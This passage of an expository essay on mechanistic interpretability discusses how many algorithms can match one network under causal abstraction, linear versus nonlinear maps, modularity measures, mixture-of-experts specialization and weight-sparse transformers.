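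These numbers overstate how much the explanations differ. If a circuit still works with a harmless connection added, the count includes both versions. The neuron that can be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate has two readings only because the search was limited to on and off values, and "it counts the inputs" would cover both. The circuits also passed only a weak test, in which the researchers removed everything outside each circuit at once. The six pieces that predicted "her" passed that kind of test but failed a stricter one, which might also eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But the 159 matches had already passed tests that intervene inside the network, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

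### When the map does the computing

Méloux and colleagues only allowed each variable to correspond to a group of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under five conditions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it:

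1. One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs always leave each layer in different states.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit in the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second condition is the main constraint on a match. The network that held a + b and c could not match algorithm 2 because it violated this condition, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) left its middle layer in the same state. A tiny change removes the obstacle. Suppose the first neuron holds 1.001a + b, the second still holds c, and the network rounds its output to a whole number. For small whole numbers, it gives the same answers as before, but the first neuron now holds 3.001 for (1, 2, 3) and 3.002 for (2, 1, 3).

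A flexible enough map can read a from the thousandths, work out b, and calculate T. To swap T from (4, 5, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3), it keeps a = 1, takes b = 5 and c = 7, and sets the neurons to 6.001 and 7. The output is 13, as algorithm 2 predicts. The network passes the test even though it rounds the thousandths away. The map has computed b + c, and the network only turns the state it receives into an answer. A linear map can't do this, because no weighted sum of the two neurons separates a from b.

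The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of map, including a flexible one made from a reversible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which suggests that the network makes its comparisons early. The flexible map matched almost perfectly in all three layers, so its results don't indicate where the comparisons happen. It even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

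A more striking result came from Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences by naming the recipient when, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names recur and so determines which name should come next. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with the flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before any training. The untrained models had random weights and couldn't complete these sentences, so the match can't reflect an algorithm they had learned.

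Training such a map doesn't always succeed. For the task with pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. Accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, about what guessing between "yes" and "no" would give. They suspect their flexible map was still too small. So in practice "any algorithm" means any algorithm for which one can train a large enough map.

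### Should the map be linear?

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so if a weighted sum can recover a variable, the network can probably use that variable too. The Pythia experiments give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map is more informative here, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too can add something the model lacks.

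Networks may also represent some variables in ways that a linear map would miss. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text. A linear map can still pick out the plane containing the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, so that circle isn't such a case.

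A match found with a linear map can still be spurious. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a linear map made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations isn't a general solution, because on harder tasks they failed to find meaningful representations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

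### Testing the match on new inputs

A better way to detect a map that does the computing itself is to test it on inputs unlike its training inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and its accuracy was low. If the map had found a variable that the model uses for names in general, it should have worked for the new names too.

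Geiger and colleagues treat generalization as central in their reply, but they also accept much of what Sutter and colleagues proved. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map, however complicated, gives the right results under interventions, but this doesn't settle whether the match explains the network's behaviour.

Another circuit for the task with two pairs illustrates this. One unit records whether the first pair matches. A second unit works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies that answer. If we allow an intervention that replaces a unit's rule, there is a map under which the circuit implements the algorithm that compares the pairs separately and then compares the verdicts. To make the circuit act as if the first pair didn't match, we set the first unit to "no" and replace the second unit's rule with one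 that depends only on the second pair and gives "yes" when those two objects differ. Most people would deny that the circuit implements this algorithm, because the first unit has no effect on the answer.

For a single, precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues think this is as much as we could ask for. But researchers usually want to know what a system will do next. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing verdicts, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. That expectation assumes the child will use the same steps on the new objects, and a map tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to think so.

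There is some evidence that good matches support such predictions. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues, using only linear maps, located variables that a language model used to decide whether a price lay between two numbers. The variables helped them predict whether the model would still answer correctly when an irrelevant detail of the question changed, such as the price being in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This is better evidence for a match than a high score on the original questions, because the researchers could not have fitted the map to the new ones.

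Simplicity could also help if it applied to the map as well as the algorithm. A map that extracts thousandths, subtracts and adds is more complicated than one that copies two neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that people and neural networks both tend to favour compact solutions when they learn, so a system is more likely to have learned a simple algorithm for a task than a convoluted one. But someone has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over probes produced several proposals but no agreement.

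### One set of joints or several

Most of these replies assume that we should try to reduce the number of matches. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of their field as carving networks "at their joints", which suggests that the joints are there to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a network is well defined. This is an argument for realism about explanations, but it doesn't require a network to have only one. Both algorithms for adding three numbers fit the network perfectly, so a well-defined measure of fit would give them the same score.

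In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". They think it leads researchers to treat feature splitting as a sign that they haven't found the true features, when dictionaries of different sizes may suit different purposes. Biologists explain some things by organs and others by cells or molecules, and don't regard one of these levels as the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best choice to depend on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or understanding how it generalizes.

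The examples from biology are easier because they describe the same system at different levels of detail. We can describe a neuron as firing or as opening and closing channels in its membrane, and the two descriptions are compatible because the channels explain the firing. Algorithms 1 and 2 are answers to the same question at the same level of detail, so a difference in levels doesn't explain how both can be acceptable.

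In 1971 the biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that an organism does indefinitely many things, and that how we divide it into parts can depend on which of them we want to explain. The resulting divisions need not line up with one another. For instance, the heart's sound and its pumping have different mechanisms. A few years later William Wimsatt compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity gives roughly the same boundaries each time, whereas dividing the fly by organ, cell type or chemical reaction gives different ones.

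Wimsatt's comparison suggests that a system has clearer natural boundaries the more that different ways of dividing it agree. By this standard the mitochondrion has clear boundaries, since microscopy, enzyme tests and Mitchell's account of ATP production all place one at its inner membrane. Researchers could check whether the units found from a neural network's activations, from its weights and from a proposed algorithm also have the same boundaries.

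### Engineers disagree too

One might suspect that decompositions multiply only because nobody fully understands brains or trained networks. But engineers also divide the same device in different ways, even when they designed it themselves. van Eck (2011), in *Functional Decomposition*, studied how they do this for electrical and mechanical products. They use the word "function" in at least three ways, which give different descriptions of an electric screwdriver:

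| What "function" refers to | Description of the screwdriver |
|---|---|
| A conversion of materials, energy and signals | Turns screws and electricity into screws, torque, heat and noise |
| The desired effect of that conversion | Loosens and tightens screws |
| The purpose of the device | Connects materials |

Each can lead to a different list of simpler operations. For instance, a list of conversions has to account for the heat and noise, while a list of desired effects can ignore them. Engineers find it hard to translate one kind of list into another, and the differences also make it harder for computer systems to exchange information. Van Eck found that engineers choose different kinds of decomposition even for the same objective. He thinks this is rational, because engineers want different things from a decomposition and have no common rule for ranking them.

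He also finds that the lists overlap considerably in content and develops ways to convert some of them into others. Translation is difficult and sometimes incomplete, but engineers with different decompositions aren't describing unrelated devices, and their disagreement doesn't make it uncertain how a screwdriver works.

### When the choice matters

Several decompositions are harmless when they can all be true together. They may explain different phenomena, as with the heart's sound and its pumping, or describe the same device in different terms, as with the screwdriver. The two algorithms for addition are also compatible as long as we use them only to predict the effect of swapping pairs of neurons. They become misleading if we use them for more. For example, someone who takes algorithm 1 to mean that a single neuron holds a + b will expect damage to that neuron to affect both numbers, but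 in the three-neuron network, damaging one neuron affects only one number.

Choosing between two accounts is a real problem when they give incompatible answers to the same question and the evidence fits both. For example, Sternberg's response times fit both the account that people compare a number with a remembered list one entry at a time and the account that they compare it with all the entries at once. At most one of these accounts is right about a given person on a given occasion, and which one, if either, depends on what happens in that person's brain.

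All of a trained network's numbers can be inspected, so if two accounts of it conflict, the missing evidence must come from untried inputs or interventions. For example, we could add 0.01 to the first neuron in the network that holds 1.001a + b. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neuron would then hold 3.011. The network would still output 6, because it rounds, but the map would give a as 11, and swapping in T would give 23 instead of 13. This small disturbance shows that the match with algorithm 2 depends on a detail that makes no difference to the network's normal behaviour.

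The 85 circuits for XOR may include both kinds of case. If two circuits can each do the job alone, neither account is wrong, and someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both. But the claim that the intact network relies on one of them conflicts with the same claim about the other. Removing each from the intact network could show which claim is right. Likewise, dictionaries that differ between seeds are compatible if they only divide the same plane of activations into different directions, but they conflict if someone claims that one dictionary's directions are the network's own parts.

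Two conflicting accounts of a network may make the same predictions for every input and every intervention. No experiment could then favour one of them, and researchers could choose only by simplicity or convenience. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same experimental predictions. The matches that Sutter and colleagues found are different, because one of them failed on sentences with new names.

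## Do networks divide into modules, and can they be trained to?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping each operation in one place, but engineers usually care about this when they design a product. The mechanical engineer Nam Suh expressed their ideal with a *design matrix*. Each row stands for an operation the product must perform, each column for a part, and each entry is how much the operation changes when someone adjusts the part by one unit. If all the entries off the diagonal are zero, every operation has its own part.

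| Design matrix, row by row | Effect on the three operations of adjusting part 1 by one unit | Adjustments to parts 1, 2 and 3 that raise operation 1 by 4 and change nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Triangular: (2, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 2) | 2, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −0.5 |
| Full: (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) | 2, 1, 1 | 3, −1, −1 |

With the diagonal matrix, an engineer can adjust part 1 and ignore the others. With the triangular matrix, adjusting part 1 changes all three operations, but the engineer can then correct operation 2 with part 2 and operation 3 with part 3, because part 2 doesn't affect operation 1 and part 3 doesn't affect operations 1 or 2. With the full matrix, no order works because each adjustment disturbs operations that were already right, so the engineer has to work out all three adjustments together.

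We can fill in a similar matrix for a neural network by ablating groups of units one at a time and measuring the effect on several tasks. If the matrix were diagonal, we could tell from ablation alone which group each task depends on. But a task may involve many operations, and a group with a backup would have only zeros, because ablating it wouldn't affect any task.

### Modular weights without simpler decisions

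Early research measured modularity in two ways. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped a network's neurons so that connections were strong within groups and weak between them. They found that trained networks often divided more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. Also in 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for operations by training *weight masks*. A mask switches off most of a network's weights and leaves the others unchanged, so that what remains can do one chosen sub-task. They found that networks tend not to reuse weights when the same operation comes up in two places. In 2023 Michael Lepori and colleagues used a similar method and often found subnetworks that they could remove without destroying the operations other subnetworks perform.

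Masks can mislead, because even random weights often contain a subnetwork that does a task. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

A network can score higher on a measure of modularity without becoming simpler in what it does. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a trained vision transformer by removing its less important weights. Modularity, measured as the gap between how cleanly the network and a shuffled copy divide into groups, rose from 0.27 in the original to 0.54 with 70 per cent of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90 per cent removed. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class of picture, such as alligators. This took an average of 15 per cent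 of the 74,160 nodes in the original network, and slightly more in the pruned networks. The sets from the pruned networks contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

### Units for language and grammar

Better evidence of specialization comes from language models. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas to identify the units in a model that respond most selectively to language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which applies the method to other abilities, reports that ablating these units significantly impaired performance on language tasks.

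*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified "key" neurons for four parts of speech and measured how often ablating them changed the part of speech. This happened for about 59 per cent of adjectives, 46 per cent of verbs, 37 per cent of adverbs and 22 per cent of nouns. Ablating random neurons changed the part of speech less than 5 per cent of the time in all four categories.

The key neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But these figures only measure how ablating each category's neurons affects that same category. To establish a dissociation, we would also need to know whether ablating the verb neurons spares nouns.

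### Dividing a classifier by its answers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for when someone can divide a trained classifier. For each class, they train a mask that keeps some of the network's units and removes the others. This gives one smaller network per class, and the class whose network gives the highest score is the answer. The division succeeds if it meets three conditions:

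- Near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input could change the answer, the smaller networks together disagree with the original at most 10 per cent of the time.
- The overlap between any two of them is at most 0.5. Overlap is the number of units in both, divided by the number in at least one.
- Each leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original's units.

Most inputs are easy, so two networks can have nearly the same overall accuracy and still treat the difficult cases differently. The test therefore used inputs near the decision boundary, taken as the 20% for which the original network's two highest scores were closest.

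| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 0.052 | 0.363 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 kinds of news story | 0.213 | 0.395 | No |
| ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, 10 kinds of picture | Above 0.1 | Below 0.5 | No |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when divided and that vision models often do not. This conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one small language model on two tasks, and the division worked for only one. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so it is unclear why only one division worked.

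Even the successful case isn't much like a diagonal matrix. Each smaller network keeps half of the units, so each unit belongs to seven of the 14 networks on average. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and cover three quarters between them, so their overlap (shared units divided by units covered) would be about 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful case was 0.363, so the 14 networks overlap about as much as random halves would. The result shows that the original network has enough spare capacity for a different half of it to handle each class, but it doesn't show that the network consists of 14 parts.

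The overlap condition is still useful. When Lee and colleagues removed single weights instead of whole units, disagreement fell to 0.01, but the 14 networks were almost the same, with an overlap of 0.99.

### How separate must two modules be?

If ordinary training doesn't produce separate parts, one could build the separation in and hope that the operations follow. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests this with two small networks, or modules, joined by a limited number of connections. Each module sees its own handwritten digit, and together they must report one of the two digits. Which one they must report depends on whether the digits have the same parity, meaning both are odd or both are even. The task is about as nearly decomposable as a task can be, because each module could recognise its own digit and pass on only whether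 it is odd.

Béna and Goodman measure the separation with a standard score called Q, which is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share we would expect from random wiring. Suppose each module has n neurons and all n² possible connections inside it, and a fraction p of the n² possible connections runs in each direction between the modules. The share inside is then 2n²/(2n² + 2pn²), or 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would put half of them inside, so

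Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

| Connections between modules, as a share of those possible (p) | Q |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 18% | 0.35 |
| 11% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.49 |
| None | 0.50 |

One test of specialization measured how well a newly trained reader could identify each digit from one module's activity. In the 2021 version of the study, the score was the difference between a module's accuracy on its own digit and its accuracy on the other, divided by the sum of the two. A module with 90 per cent accuracy on its own digit and 30 per cent on the other would score 0.5.

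In the 2021 version, two of the three measures of specialization began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, which meant that fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules existed. At a Q of 0.35, the modules could have almost no specialization. The 2025 version used smaller modules, of 25 neurons each, and found only weak specialization even at a Q above 0.4.

Limited resources also made a difference. When each module saw only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on how few connections there were between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, it depended more on module size, because a module with enough neurons could recognise both digits by itself. Specialization also disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since one digit then gives a lot of information about the other. These networks are very small, and the exact thresholds won't carry over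 to a brain or a language model, but they show that we can't infer separate operations from moderately separate wiring.

Networks can also be trained directly to separate operations. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to hold two independent items in memory. With ordinary training, their neurons responded to mixtures of the two. The neurons specialised only when the training also penalised two groups of them for carrying the same information. The groups specialised before their connections became more separate.

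### What the experts in a language model do

Many large language models already have built-in modules. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer has several alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each word. In 2024, Mixtral's developers checked whether its experts specialised in subjects such as chemistry or law, and found no obvious division by topic. The router used much the same mix of experts for biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they found were closer to syntax, such as sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Later that year, OLMoE's developers found that some of its experts did favour particular subjects and words. OLMoE has 64 smaller experts per layer, compared with Mixtral's eight.

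Engineers usually train the router to use all the experts about equally, so that none is wasted. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that this balancing can hinder specialization. An expert that handled only chemistry would be idle most of the time, which the balancing discourages. Even if an expert receives only chemistry, we know only when it is active, not which operation it performs. Neurons inside the experts still respond to several unrelated kinds of input, according to 2026 work by Guo and others cited in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026).

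### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get simpler operations by removing most connections throughout the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could affect only a few others.

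They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other node fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

Part of this reduction may come from counting connections instead of nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one might have 15, although both use the same 20 nodes. Zhang counted nodes for this reason. The circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand are better evidence that the operations are simpler.

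In one of these tasks, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, so a person can check every step.

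In another task, the model must decide whether to close one list or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both lists. In 20 tokens they give only 0.1, so it wrongly closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

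These examples are favourable. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. The quotation circuit was the cleanest, and they thought the other two would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. They froze everything outside a circuit at once, which is the weaker test that the six pieces for "her" passed. But they also did the reverse, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

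### How many of the remaining weights make sense?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain the weights of one of these weight-sparse transformers one at a time, without choosing a task first. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". The rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and keeping it only elsewhere undid at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new samples.

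| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| A dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but even in the best case about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Many of these weights hardly affect the predictions. Of the weights that matter most in the sparse models, roughly a quarter have a reliable rule. Such a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

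### The price in capability

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as a dense model of similar ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. They call these results preliminary.

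Korznikov and colleagues incurred a smaller penalty by restricting activations instead of weights. Each layer of their small model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute at each position. To test how interpretable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to guess where it would be active. The guesses were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model that predicted equally well with an eighth as many neurons per layer. Chance would give 50 per cent. However, each neuron in the sparse model still has a full set of weights, so its connections are harder to follow than those in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

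Because this model's neurons are mostly easy to interpret, Korznikov and colleagues also used them to check other methods. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions each found with those the neurons write. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the autoencoder averaged 0.47 and the transcoder 0.71, so neither fully recovered the neurons.

It is unclear whether the trade-off between interpretability and capability narrows as models grow. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model larger, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million weights, but even the sparsest keep one weight in ten, a much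 looser restriction than one in 1,000.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the trade-off for activations by training 35 models. If M is the number of neurons per layer in units of 256, and K is the number allowed to be active, the loss was roughly

1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent at every width, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. All 35 models had five layers and were trained on short children's stories, so the formula may not hold for large models. Widening also had a limit in these experiments. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 23 per cent of the neurons were almost never active.
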